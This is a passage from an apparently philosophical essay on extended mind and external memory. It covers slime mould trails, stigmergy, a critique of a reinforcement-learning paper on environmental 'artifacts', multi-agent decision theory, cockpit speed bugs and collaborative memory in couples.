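People did move somewhat differently with each tool. With the torch, the strength of the long-range relation varied more across time scales, and people returned to earlier positions less often, which suggests they explored more. So the measures can detect differences in how people use a tool.

The experiment lacks the comparisons needed to answer the question of parts and causes. Favela and colleagues didn't record eye movements when people could see, and relied on other studies to argue that these would have shown a similar pattern. They also didn't analyse anyone waving an empty hand or using a tool that didn't work. A hand can't jump, so its position always depends on where it was just before, with or without a rod. We can't use values from the mouse experiment as a baseline because they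 come from an analysis of acceleration instead of position.

The analysis also used only 344 of a possible 608 trials for 19 people with two tools. A bigger problem is inferring what is part of a system from a pattern in the movements. Favela and colleagues call self-similarity, the repetition of a pattern at different scales, only part of the case for a single system, and they mention that it also occurs in heartbeats, social networks and the World Wide Web. Even if self-similarity reliably identified single systems, it would not show which of them were agents.

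A better experiment would include something closely coupled to the person that everyone agrees is not part of her. For example, a blindfolded participant could hold the rod against a door panel that a motor moves in response to her pushes. If her movements had the same pattern with the panel as with the rod alone, the measure would be detecting close coupling. If the pattern appeared only without the panel, Favela and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that the rod had become part of the system that perceives the doorway.

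## When does a trace left in the world count as memory?

Otto writes in his notebook so that he can read it later, but agents leave most traces without that purpose. A woman who crosses a muddy field leaves footprints whether she wants to or not. If it gets foggy, she can follow them back to the gate, and they will help her as much as remembering the way would. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook both as memory and as part of Otto, but these are separate claims. Someone could accept that the footprints are a kind of memory and still say that they are part of the woman's environment rather than part of her.

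### Building without a plan

Termites build mounds that can be more than six metres high, though presumably no termite has any idea of the whole. In 1959 the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term "stigmergy" for his explanation of how termites coordinate this work, as Ric Sims (2025) recounts in *Traces of thinking*. Each termite adds a pheromone, a chemical that other termites can smell, to the pellet of sand it is carrying. It tends to drop the pellet where the smell is already strong enough, which makes the smell there stronger. Two piles that rise close together lean towards each other and eventually form an arch.

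Stigmergy is coordination in which a trace left by one action prompts or guides the next. The same animal can perform both actions. The wasp *Abispa ephippium* builds her clay nest alone, and the shape of the nest at each stage triggers the next stage. If an experimenter makes a hole in the side of a nearly finished nest, the wasp builds a complete new nest on top of the old one instead of mending the hole.

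The half-built nest therefore serves one function of memory by keeping the builder's place in a long task. This is reliable only while nothing except her own building changes the nest's shape. If she remembered what she had done that morning, she would not start over when she found a hole.

A river also cuts a channel that guides later water, but few people would say that the river remembers its course. If the nest is a better candidate for memory than the channel, the reason must involve the wasp that uses it.

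### A slime mould in a trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with many nuclei and no brain, leaves clear, non-living slime wherever it crawls. In the wild, according to Aeon's *What can slime mould teach us about biological memory*, these trails mostly lie where a slime mould has already eaten the food, so avoiding them would help it. But avoiding old ground doesn't by itself show that an organism uses its trail. In *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, Reid, Beekman and colleagues point out that an organism could also avoid old ground by searching systematically or remembering where it has been.

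Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, tested the trail directly, first by giving slime moulds a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with the same food at each end. When one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean one. When both arms had slime, the moulds crossed it and showed no preference, so slime deters them but doesn't stop them.

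The main experiment used a problem from robotics. The researchers put a U-shaped barrier of dry plastic between the slime mould and a well of sugar solution, with the open end facing the slime mould. The sugar spread through the agar jelly under the barrier, so a slime mould that only moved towards more sugar would crawl into the U and get stuck. To get out, it had to move away from the food for a while.

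Half of the 48 slime moulds started on clean agar, and half on agar that other slime moulds had coated with slime by crawling over it for two days. Within 120 hours, 96% of those on clean agar had reached the sugar, compared with only 33% of those on coated agar. Those on coated agar also stayed in the trap longer and spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. The two groups moved at about the same speed. Without a barrier, the coating made no significant difference, and only one slime mould in each group failed to arrive, so the coating doesn't seem to have stopped them from sensing the sugar.

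The experiment is convincing because the coating left the slime in place but removed what a slime mould could learn from it. A slime mould on clean agar finds slime only where it has already been, whereas on coated agar it finds slime everywhere and can't use it to tell where it has been. A simpler comparison, with and without slime, could not have separated the effect of this information from the substance's other effects.

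Reid and colleagues also claim strong support for the theory that chemicals left in the environment were the first step in the evolution of memory. The experiment can't show whether external or internal memory came first, because it involves one living species, which also stores information inside its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, describes how the tubes in the slime mould's network thicken near food, which affects its response when it next meets food in the same direction. The trap experiment shows that a trail can do a job many people associate with a brain, which is compatible with either order.

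### Whose memory is the slime?

Reid and colleagues define memory as storing and retrieving information about past events, and the trail fits that definition easily. Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, make the stronger claim that the trail is part of the slime mould's cognition, even though the organism has no nervous system. They start from Baluška and Levin's definition of biological memory as a change in an organism's internal structure that results from experience, is specific to a stimulus, and alters how the organism responds later. If location makes no difference in itself, as the parity principle implies, they can drop "internal", and the trail meets the rest of the definition.

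This is harder to accept when two slime moulds share a dish, because each avoids the other's trail just as it avoids its own. Sims and Kiverstein say that a trail belongs to its maker if the maker uses it, and to both organisms jointly if the other one uses it.

One of Ric Sims's two objections is that a slime mould can't tell whose trail it has met, so only an observer who had seen the trail being laid could say whose memory it was. This is too strict a test for memory. People can't always tell whether they remember a childhood fall or have only heard about it from family, but if they do remember it, the memory is theirs even when they are unsure.

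He also objects that whether the two slime moulds share a memory would then depend on whether they happen to cross each other's trails. This seems right to me. A fox can follow a rabbit's tracks through snow, but it would be odd to say that the fox and the rabbit share a memory.

Ric Sims would rather not call the trail a memory at all. On his account, cognition consists of processes that a trace coordinates towards a goal. The trace has to reflect the current state of the task and prompt the next step, and evolution, learning or culture must have made the agents sensitive to it over a longer period. A website with a museum's address may prompt someone to set off, but it doesn't change as she walks. The blue dot on her phone's map does, so he counts the dot, but not the website, as part of the cognitive system. Otto's notebook also seems to fail this test, since the words "53rd Street" don't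 change as he walks to the museum.

Ric Sims's requirement of a history lets him deny that the river is a cognitive system. Some drops of oil can move through a liquid by themselves, follow chemical gradients and even solve mazes. Sims denies that they are cognitive systems, because moving does them no good and no process of selection has made the gradient matter to them. The same reasoning applies to water in a channel. He says that the trail left by each of the two slime moulds guides whichever of them meets it, but that they don't form a group with a common task. If one fails to find food, there is more for the other, whereas a badly built mound threatens every termite.

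His best human example is an experiment with bartenders, who often keep track of a large order by putting out the right kinds of glass in the right places. When King Beach made experienced bartenders use identical opaque black glasses, they made 17 times as many errors. This change resembles the coated agar, because the glasses were still on the bar but no longer differed from one another. The philosopher Richard Menary calls the row of glasses an external memory store, while Ric Sims calls it a trace that coordinates the work. Both descriptions predict that black glasses will cause mistakes.

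His account avoids the question of who owns a trail, but it is very broad. He says that even a bacterium swimming towards sugar engages in stigmergy, because its earlier swimming put it in the position that now guides what it does next. But a bacterium's position moves with it, as a robot's heading does. The comparison between the slime mould's trail and memory depends on the trail staying on the agar after the slime mould has left.

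### Michaelian's verdict

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that people who compare notebooks with memory misunderstand memory. He thinks human memory meets only the first of Clark and Chalmers' four conditions, that the store is always there to consult. He thinks it fails the other three because people can't retrieve much of what they have stored at any given moment, they store information they never believed if it seems relevant, and they judge the source and reliability of what they recall before accepting it.

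He first tries looser conditions:

1. The agent has constant access to the resource.
2. At least some of the information is available in the right circumstances.
3. The agent decides whether to endorse what it retrieves, and trusts some of it.
4. Whether information gets stored depends on its relevance to the agent.

Otto's notebook still passes, but Michaelian finds even these conditions unsatisfactory because they leave out that human memory is constructive. People change a memory as they store it and may change it again when they recall it. Studies of the brain suggest that the same network supports remembering the past, imagining the future and finding one's way. A notebook is for keeping information unchanged, but Michaelian concludes that memory preserves information only as a means of producing useful representations of situations, including ones that haven't happened.

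He concludes that external memory is not memory, much as fool's gold is not gold. He doesn't think this refutes the extended mind. A notebook may still do something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, but it would not be remembering.

Michaelian admits that any account of what memory is for is somewhat speculative. Even if his is right, it concerns human memory for facts and events, so it is a strange standard for a slime mould. If memory has to be constructive in the way he describes, then the thickened tubes inside *Physarum* are no more memory than the trail outside it, since nobody supposes that the slime mould imagines its future. His argument therefore gives no reason to treat the trail differently because it is outside. If memory only has to store information about the past that guides later behaviour, both the tubes and the trail qualify. Whether the trail counts as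 memory depends on which sense of the word is meant, and biologists who study simple organisms have good reason to use the broader one.

### The folded page

Theorists of learning machines also need the broader sense. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (April 2026) tried to define precisely when an environment works as an agent's memory. Their agent has only ordinary movements and observations, unlike the cart of Peshkin and colleagues, which had explicit memory bits to set. They keep the boundary between agent and environment where it was.

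They use the word "artifact" for an observation that guarantees something about the past. An observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if, whenever the agent observes $o$, it must have observed $o'$ before:

$$O_t = o \;\Rightarrow\; O_{t'} = o' \ \text{ for some } t' \text{ with } 0 < t' < t.$$

In one example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she knows that she saw it unfolded earlier. The folded page is therefore an artifact of the unfolded one. In the diagram of this example, seeing the fold at step 5 implies that she saw the unfolded page at step 2.

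Their main theorem is that an artifact lets an agent leave something out of its record of the past. Let $H$ be a history of $m$ observations, with the actions in between, that ends with the artifact $o$. Suppose the agent made the earlier observation $o'$ exactly $k$ steps before, and let $H'$ be the same history without it. Then

$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H'),$$

so the shorter record predicts the next observation as well as the longer one. To prove this, they split the information in the full history into two parts:

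$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H') + I(O_{t+1};O_{t-k}\mid H').$$

The last term measures what the deleted observation adds to the rest. The rest includes $o$, which guarantees that the deleted observation was $o'$, so the deleted observation adds nothing. For example, if Alice can see the fold, she doesn't also need to remember seeing the page flat.

### When was the page unfolded?

The proof assumes that $o'$ occurred exactly $k$ steps earlier, but the definition requires only that it occurred at some earlier time. Suppose a folded page guarantees that Alice saw it unfolded on at least one of the last two days, and we delete yesterday from her record. If the record shows that the page was unfolded the day before yesterday, the guarantee is already met, so she may or may not have seen it unfolded yesterday. If the three possible histories were equally likely, deleting yesterday loses one bit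 of information. That bit may matter, for example if a library fine depends on which days she was reading. The theorem therefore needs a narrower definition that requires the artifact to fix when the earlier observation occurred, as well as that it occurred.

A fixed first observation makes the definition far too easy to meet. Suppose the first thing Alice observes is always the same alarm clock. Anything she sees later guarantees that she has seen the clock, so a bus, a sandwich and the folded page are all artifacts of it. Martin and colleagues exclude observations made at time zero, but they number the first observation in a history as 1, so the exclusion doesn't cover the clock. Even if they started from zero, a second observation that never varied would cause the same problem. An agent can leave such an observation out of its record, but only because something that is always the same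 never carried any information.

In other cases the definition is too strict. A chalk cross that a walker leaves at a fork does not count as an artifact if there is even a small chance that someone else drew it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that external memory need not always give certainty, and they leave the uncertain cases for later work.

Requiring certainty also causes a problem in the paper's test for whether an environment serves as memory. The test compares the environment with an "artifactless copy", which has enough added noise that no observation guarantees an earlier one. This noise can be arbitrarily small. If the fold is right 99 times in 100 in the copy, the copy has no artifacts by definition, yet Alice would find her place almost as well as before.

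### Memory measured in weights

Martin and colleagues define externalised memory by how much capacity an agent needs. Suppose an agent with capacity $C$ achieves performance $P$ in an environment with artifacts. It externalises memory if every agent of the same design with capacity no greater than $C$ does worse than $P$ in a copy of that environment without the artifacts. Their experiments instead test whether a smaller agent with an artifact does at least as well as a larger agent without one.

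The agents had to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had its own pattern of 8 by 8 pixels, about a tenth of them black. The full view was 24 by 24 pixels, covering the agent's cell and the eight around it, and never showed walls, the goal or the agent's own position. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the agent back to the start, so the total reward equals the number of arrivals. The researchers repeated each test with 30 random starting points for learning, known as seeds.

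The simplest agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move by multiplying every visible pixel by a learned weight and adding up the results. These agents had between 16 and 576 weights for each move. In some tests the grid also showed a path or a set of large shapes as landmarks. The average numbers of arrivals were:

| What the grid showed | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
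|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that veers off before the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Path from a random walk | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

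With the shortest path visible, agents with 16 weights reached the goal more than three times as often as agents with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues say that the agent has externalised at most 48 weights, the difference between the two. But if extra weights generally help, the path must have replaced more than 48, because 64 weights without a path weren't nearly enough to match the smaller agent. Judging from the first row, an agent without a path needs between 64 and 256 weights to do as well.

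The number of weights doesn't measure memory alone, however, because each weight belongs to a pixel, so an agent with fewer weights also sees less. With 16 weights, it sees only the middle 4 by 4 pixels of its own cell. When a tenth of pixels are black, about 19% of such patches contain no black pixels, so around 30 of the 169 cells would look identical. A line on the floor helps such an agent tell where it is, as seeing more of each cell would.

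Martin and colleagues also tested deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the values with a neural network and always received the full view. This was a fairer test, and the effect was smaller but still present. Networks with three layers of 16 units averaged 3,658 arrivals without a path and 4,313 with the shortest path. Two-layer networks of the same width, which have fewer weights, averaged 4,191 with the shortest path, so they also outperformed the larger networks without a path.

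The theorem doesn't explain either result, because it concerns how much of its history an agent has to keep, and these agents keep none. They choose each move from their current observation alone. The path reduced the number of weights they needed to learn a good rule for moving.

### A path nobody walked

The shortest path was marked on the grid before the agent took its first step. It would have looked the same whatever the agent did, so it carries no information about the agent's actions. It shows where the goal is, which the experimenters knew but the agent had never discovered. The path is therefore a cue, like a signpost that helps a stranger on her first visit.

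Martin and colleagues suggest that another agent could have left a fixed path behind, in which case the path would be a trace of that agent's past, not the learner's. They also infer from the fixed paths that reading may matter more than writing when an agent learns to navigate. Alternatively, their test may not distinguish memory from other things that are useful to look at.

The landmarks support this second explanation. They were shapes such as diamonds and rings that recorded nobody's movements, yet agents with 256 weights and landmarks passed the test against agents with 400 weights and no landmarks. Even the path that veered off before the goal was as useful as the shortest path to agents with 576 weights. Agents with landmarks had no path to follow and still did better than with an empty grid. This counts against the argument in Martin and colleagues' discussion that the agents followed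 paths because otherwise they would have done no better than with an empty grid. Anything that makes cells easier to tell apart could raise the number of arrivals.

The empty grid has a related problem as a control. Every trip starts from the same cell, so if the view from there is unique, an agent that sees any other view must already have seen that one. The empty grid is therefore full of artifacts under the published definition. Removing the path was a sensible way to test whether it helped, but it didn't produce the artifactless copy that the definition of externalised memory requires.

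### The agent's own trail

The fading path is much closer to what the slime mould does. As an agent moved, it left a few dark pixels between one cell and the next, and the simulation erased pixels at random. With the settings Martin and colleagues used, a mark lasted about 140 steps on average, long enough for an agent that had learned a short route to meet its own marks on later trips. They gave the agent no reward for leaving or following marks.

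Only linear agents took part, because the DQN agents couldn't learn to do well on a grid that kept changing. The fading path raised the average number of arrivals at all five capacities, but the agents passed the statistical test only at 256 weights. They passed partly because agents without a path, the comparison group, oddly did worse with 400 weights than with 256. Agents with 256 weights and a fading path averaged 7,599 arrivals, compared with 6,434 for 400 weights without a path and 6,842 for 256 weights without one. The 757 difference between the two 256-weight groups has a standard error of about 530, so it isn't significant at the same level.

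The formal definition compares an agent with others of the same or smaller capacity. By that standard, the case for 256 weights is weaker than the published test suggests. The path made a bigger difference at 400 weights, with 7,639 arrivals with the path and 6,434 without it. That result fails the published test, though, because agents with 576 weights and no path did slightly better. The fading path probably helped, but these numbers don't clearly show how much capacity it saved.

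They also don't show that it helped by recording the past. Reid and colleagues' coated agar suggests a better control than an empty grid. The simulation could add as many marks as before and let them fade at the same rate, but put them in randomly chosen cells. If agents still reached the goal as often, the marks would be helping only as landmarks do. If the advantage disappeared, the agents must have been using the connection between the marks and their own past locations, and it would be reasonable to call the marks a memory in the broader sense.

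### What Michaelian's criteria can support

Martin and colleagues also argue that their artifacts satisfy criteria from the philosophy of memory. They cite Michaelian and follow a summary by Sims and Kiverstein, in which a memory must benefit the agent's decisions, be open to change, and depend on a process that selects what is relevant. They say that the number of arrivals shows the benefit, that the fading path can change, and that learning is the selection process. They admit that the fixed paths can't change and suggest that the criteria may need refining.

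These are reasonable grounds for comparing the fading path with the slime trail, since Sims and Kiverstein applied the same criteria to the trail. But they don't support the claim that either is memory in Michaelian's sense. He proposed his looser conditions to improve on Clark and Chalmers' list, found that they still missed what is distinctive about memory, and concluded that things that meet them, such as Otto's notebook, are not memory. An artifact would have trouble meeting even the condition he kept from the original list, constant access, because an agent can see a mark only from close by.

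Martin and colleagues go further and call artifacts a kind of episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own past. Michaelian thinks the evidence that remembering is constructive is strongest for this kind, because remembering an event seems to use the same abilities as imagining one. By his standard, the painted path is an especially poor candidate for episodic memory. Because it never changes, it preserves what it contains better than any human memory, and he thinks human memory did not evolve for that purpose.

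## Are other agents part of the environment?

Of the walker's four sources of information at the fork, only the companion also chooses actions. Rain can blur a chalk mark, but the mark does not respond to how the walker uses it. The companion may give a different answer tomorrow because she has learned something or because she wants something else. She is plainly outside the walker in space, but it is less obvious whether a theory should treat her as just another part of the environment.

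### Averaging over someone else's choices

Suppose two people often meet on a narrow path between a hill and a stream. Each steps to one side without waiting for the other, and they can pass only if they choose different sides. Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ the first person's action and $b$ the second person's. The layout of the path determines the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ of the next situation $s'$. If the second person's policy at time $t$ is $\mu_t(b \mid s)$, the first person can average over it:

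$$P_t(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu_t(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

$P_t$ no longer represents the second person as someone who chooses. If he steps to the hill side 80% of the time, she gets past 80% of the time by stepping to the stream side, and she can treat this as a fact about the path, like the mud.

Now suppose he learns from these meetings and starts stepping to the hill side only 30% of the time. Her chance of getting past on the stream side falls to 30%, although the path is the same. In general,

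$$P_{t+1}(s' \mid s,a)-P_t(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b \big[\mu_{t+1}(b \mid s)-\mu_t(b \mid s)\big]\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

When one agent changes his policy, the rules of the other agent's environment change too, unless the new policy doesn't affect what happens next, for example if he only starts humming.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic problem with applying common learning methods to several agents at once. These methods favour whatever worked in the past, which makes sense only while the same actions keep having the same results. If both people on the path learn this way, each may adjust to what the other did before, so they switch sides together and block each other again.

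The rules become fixed again if the observer records more. Meulemans and colleagues let a policy depend on an agent's whole history, so the way someone learns is part of his policy. A man who changes sides after every two collisions follows one unchanging rule, though he looks erratic to anyone who records only the present meeting. Meulemans and colleagues average over his policy and whatever he may have seen, and call the result the first person's personal environment. Ashby's second observer similarly explained the box by its past inputs. But no complete history happens twice, so the first person can no longer find out what works by counting past outcomes.

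She could instead start with several hypotheses about her environment and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. Her predictions will converge on the truth if she gave the true hypothesis some probability at the start, a condition called having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the other person is reasoning about her in the same way. If she adds his actual policy to her hypotheses, her own best policy may change. He then has to add her new policy to his hypotheses, which may change his best policy, and so on.

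### Two players or one

In a Markov game, the others remain agents, each with its own actions and reward, and the next situation depends on what all of them do. On the path, $T$ stays the same while people learn, and their policies change. An observer can then ask how the man would respond if the woman changed her habits. $P_t$ can't be used to answer this because it includes only his current policy. To set up the game, the observer has to decide who counts as a player and what each player wants. She could also make the wind a player, but giving it a reward wouldn't help her predict the weather.

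She could also treat the pair as one agent that chooses $a$ and $b$ together. An agent in control of both bodies would send one to each side, whereas two strangers who each toss a coin pass only half the time. If $h^1$ and $h^2$ are the two people's histories and they choose independently, their joint policy has to take the form

$$\pi(a,b \mid h^1,h^2)=\pi^1(a \mid h^1)\,\pi^2(b \mid h^2).$$

A single agent doesn't face this restriction, because it can use everything both people have seen when it chooses either action. Two people can get closer to acting as a single agent by talking or by agreeing on a convention, such as always keeping to the right.

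The number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten people with four options each have 1,048,576 combinations. A more serious problem is that a single agent of this kind needs a single goal, which a group may not have. Suppose three walkers vote on where to spend the night. Their rankings, from best to worst, are hut, village, campsite; village, campsite, hut; and campsite, hut, village. Two of the three prefer the hut to the village, two prefer the village to the campsite, and two prefer the campsite to the hut. Majority voting therefore doesn't give the group a consistent ranking, even though each walker has one.

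### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the agent belongs to the world it is trying to predict. They define a universe $\lambda$ as a rule that gives the probability of the whole sequence of the agent's actions $a$ and its percepts $e$, meaning its observations and rewards. The agent considers many possible universes and gives each a weight $w$. It revises these weights after its own actions as well as after its percepts:

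$$w(\lambda \mid h,a)=w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\rho(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent gave to its own action beforehand. It can therefore learn about the rest of the world from what it does itself.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent suspects that the other player runs a program much like its own, so it assigns a probability of 3/8 to the universe where both cooperate, 3/8 to the one where both defect, and 1/8 to each of the two where they differ. If it cooperates, it can rule out the universes where it defects. The chance that the other player cooperates is then 75%, and cooperating is worth 2.25 points on average. If it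 defects, that chance is only 25% and defecting is worth 2 points on average, so the agent cooperates.

An agent that doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the other player would put the chance that the other player cooperates at 50%, whatever it chose itself. It would defect, because it would expect 3 points from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. This is causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects matter. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the rival view, evidential decision theory, partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and partly because it suits existing models that predict actions and observations together. Neither reason will persuade a critic who objects that defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

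In this framework, the other player remains part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues still divide each step of a universe into an action, which is the agent's part, and a percept, which is the environment's part. The only change is that the agent no longer assumes its own policy carries no information about the environment. They prove that an idealised agent with a preference for simple universes will always expect some mutual information between its policy and the environment, because two similar agents have a shorter description than two different ones.

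### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Two pilots landing an airliner share a goal and have a convention for nearly everything, so they are a good test of the single-agent description. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how pilots land a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. An airliner's wings are shaped for high speed, so to fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to change the wings' shape by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and most of the preparation.

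1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds.
2. She turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128.
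3. She reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot slides four black markers, known as speed bugs, to these values around the edge of his or her own airspeed dial.
4. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches one marker after another. The flying pilot calls out the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
5. On the final approach, an orange marker inside the dial shows the target speed. The pilot who is not flying calls out any difference of more than five knots.

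Someone worked out the speeds before printing the cards, so the crew only has to choose the right weight to get the right speeds. The booklet holds these pairs of weights and speeds for the life of the aircraft, while the markers hold one set of speeds for one landing. Spoken numbers last only while someone is saying them, but a pilot can hear them without looking away from the runway. Crews also use the width of the orange marker's base, though nobody designed it for this purpose. The base spans about ten knots, so the speed is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points at any part of it.

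Hutchins treats the whole cockpit as the unit that remembers the speeds, partly because an observer can see most of what the cockpit stores but has to guess what is in the pilots' heads. He also thinks it is a mistake to call the speed markers on the dial memory aids, because they leave a pilot less to remember without improving his memory. Instead of remembering each speed, reading the dial and comparing the two numbers, the pilot only has to see how close the needle is to a marker.

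This account of the task is convincing because it explains things an observer couldn't learn from knowing how good each pilot's memory is. If a relief pilot took over halfway through the descent, the markers would still be in place, and anyone with the right training could carry on. The larger unit also explains which mistakes the crew can catch. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, the pilots will see the error when they compare the two dials. If the pilot who is not flying chooses the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, and the pilots will find the error only by comparing the card with the weight on the fuel panel.

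Hutchins based his deliberately simplified account on an airline's manual and on observing more than 100 flights. He describes how a procedure works but doesn't measure how often crews make mistakes with or without the markers. His argument doesn't require the cockpit to be an agent. He calls the process memory because the crew creates a representation, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do. Under that definition, the pilots still make the choices. We can still treat the flying pilot as the agent, and his colleague and both sets of markers as his environment, without changing anything about the landing.

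### Knowing who knows

Many couples divide up what they have to remember. One partner knows where the candles are, and the other knows to ask. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes transactive memory as a shared system for taking in, storing and retrieving information. It compares this system to separate computers that each keep a directory of what is on the others. Strangers start with stereotypes about what men or women are likely to know. Partners improve on these by agreeing who will deal with what, noticing who is better at something, and remembering who heard the news first.

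Their experiment involved 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their partner, while others worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each one. The items came from seven categories, such as food, history and television. In half of the conditions, the experimenters told each person which categories to remember. After a five-minute puzzle, each person separately wrote down what they remembered. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one of them recalled.

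| | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Elsewhere the article gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, but its significance tests fit the figures in the table. Partners did better than strangers without instructions, though only just significantly and on a one-sided test, and clearly worse with instructions. Wegner and colleagues think the imposed plan interfered with one the couples already had. Partners agreed about which of them was the expert on 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for strangers.

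The scores give less support to the idea that couples divided the work. If they had, partners should have recalled fewer of the same items than strangers did. Partners without instructions recalled 18.90 items each and 31.40 different items per pair, so about 6.4 items must have been on both lists. The same calculation gives about 5.0 for strangers, and in both cases the overlap is roughly a fifth of the pair's total. Partners did better because each of them remembered more, and Wegner and colleagues also attribute the harm done by the instructions to effects on individual memory. Partners could not ask each other anything during the test, so the experiment left out the part of transactive memory that matters most in a house with no lights.

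### When remembering together makes it worse

Two people who recall a list together usually produce more items than one person would alone, but fewer than the two would produce by working separately and pooling their answers. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists* illustrates the standard measure with two people who study items A to G. Working alone, one recalls A, C and D, and the other recalls A, B, D and F, so their pooled score is five different items. According to *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, collaborative inhibition occurs with word lists, prose and pictures.

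The leading explanation, which Basden and colleagues proposed in 1997, is that each person organises the material in her own way while studying it. One may group the animals together, while another makes up a story. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* explains that hearing someone else's items in a different order disrupts a person's own way of recalling the list. People working alone also often recall fewer of the remaining items when an experimenter gives them part of the list as a hint. If a few printed words can disrupt recall in this way, the disruption doesn't depend on the words coming from another agent.

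These findings are compatible with those of Wegner and colleagues, whose couples did not talk while recalling the items. Their scores were pooled, and psychologists use pooled scores as the baseline for judging recall in conversation. Studies of couples who do talk give mixed results. In *We remember, we forget*, older couples did several memory tasks separately and then together two weeks later. Some couples did worse together than their pooled scores and others did better, and the successful ones tended to use strategies as a pair. Practice may have raised the later scores and the delay may have lowered them, so the differences between couples are more informative than whether any one couple improved. Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2019), in *Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples*, also note that results vary among people who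 are close.

A group that shows collaborative inhibition can still be a single system. Two unconnected memories would reach the pooled score exactly, so a shortfall shows that the people are affecting each other. It also shows that connecting two memories doesn't automatically produce a better memory. The cockpit crew avoids much of the problem because the card and the markers keep the numbers in view while the pilots talk.

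### Can a partner hold someone's beliefs?

Clark and Chalmers suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory could do for the other what Otto's notebook does for Otto. They see no reason in principle why some of a person's beliefs could not be in someone else's head, given enough trust, reliance and access. Access, at least, is realistic, since the couples in the 1991 experiment saw each other an average of six and a half days a week.

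A companion can forget, lie or refuse to answer. Forgetting doesn't rule her out as part of the walker's memory, because people's own memories also fail. Lying is different from ordinary error, even when it is just as rare. If a careless companion gives the wrong direction one time in ten, at random, a majority vote over several of her answers helps, as it did with the cart's unreliable memory bit. Suppose another companion is also wrong one time in ten, but only when the right answer would take them past the house of someone she wants to avoid. She would tell the same lie each time she was asked, so a majority vote wouldn't help. To correct for the lie, the walker has to know what her companion wants, which is never necessary with a notebook.

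Someone with their own aims can still be part of a larger system. Ric Sims, in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*, gives the example of a roundabout. Every driver wants to get through as quickly as possible, and perhaps none of them cares whether traffic flows smoothly, but the road and the rules make their competing aims produce that result. Similarly, a museum can pursue its purpose even if some of its staff work there only for the wages. Sims accepts that the parts of a cognitive system can be cognitive systems themselves.

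Sims's test for a goal is that a system reaches much the same result from different starting points, as a dog chasing a stick does and the stick doesn't. He also requires the system to respond when its task changes, as a driver does by calling for help after a collision on the roundabout. The second requirement rules out a marble, which would pass the first because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it.

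But no driver on the roundabout is part of another driver. Sims's argument supports counting the walker and her companion as parts of a pair, while Clark and Chalmers need the companion's memory to be part of the walker. If an observer counts that memory as part of the walker, the companion still decides what to share from it, so the enlarged walker chooses partly according to the companion's reward. This makes no practical difference when the two women want the same things, and a devoted companion may be as dependable as a notebook. When they disagree, an observer who has merged them can't explain why the walker's own "memory" is leading her away from the hut.

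So unreliability doesn't exclude the companion, but her separate aims are a good reason to describe her as another agent, perhaps in a group with the walker. This isn't conclusive, because one person can also have conflicting aims. For example, someone who puts her alarm clock across the room at night is working against what she will want in the morning.

### Messages from a past self

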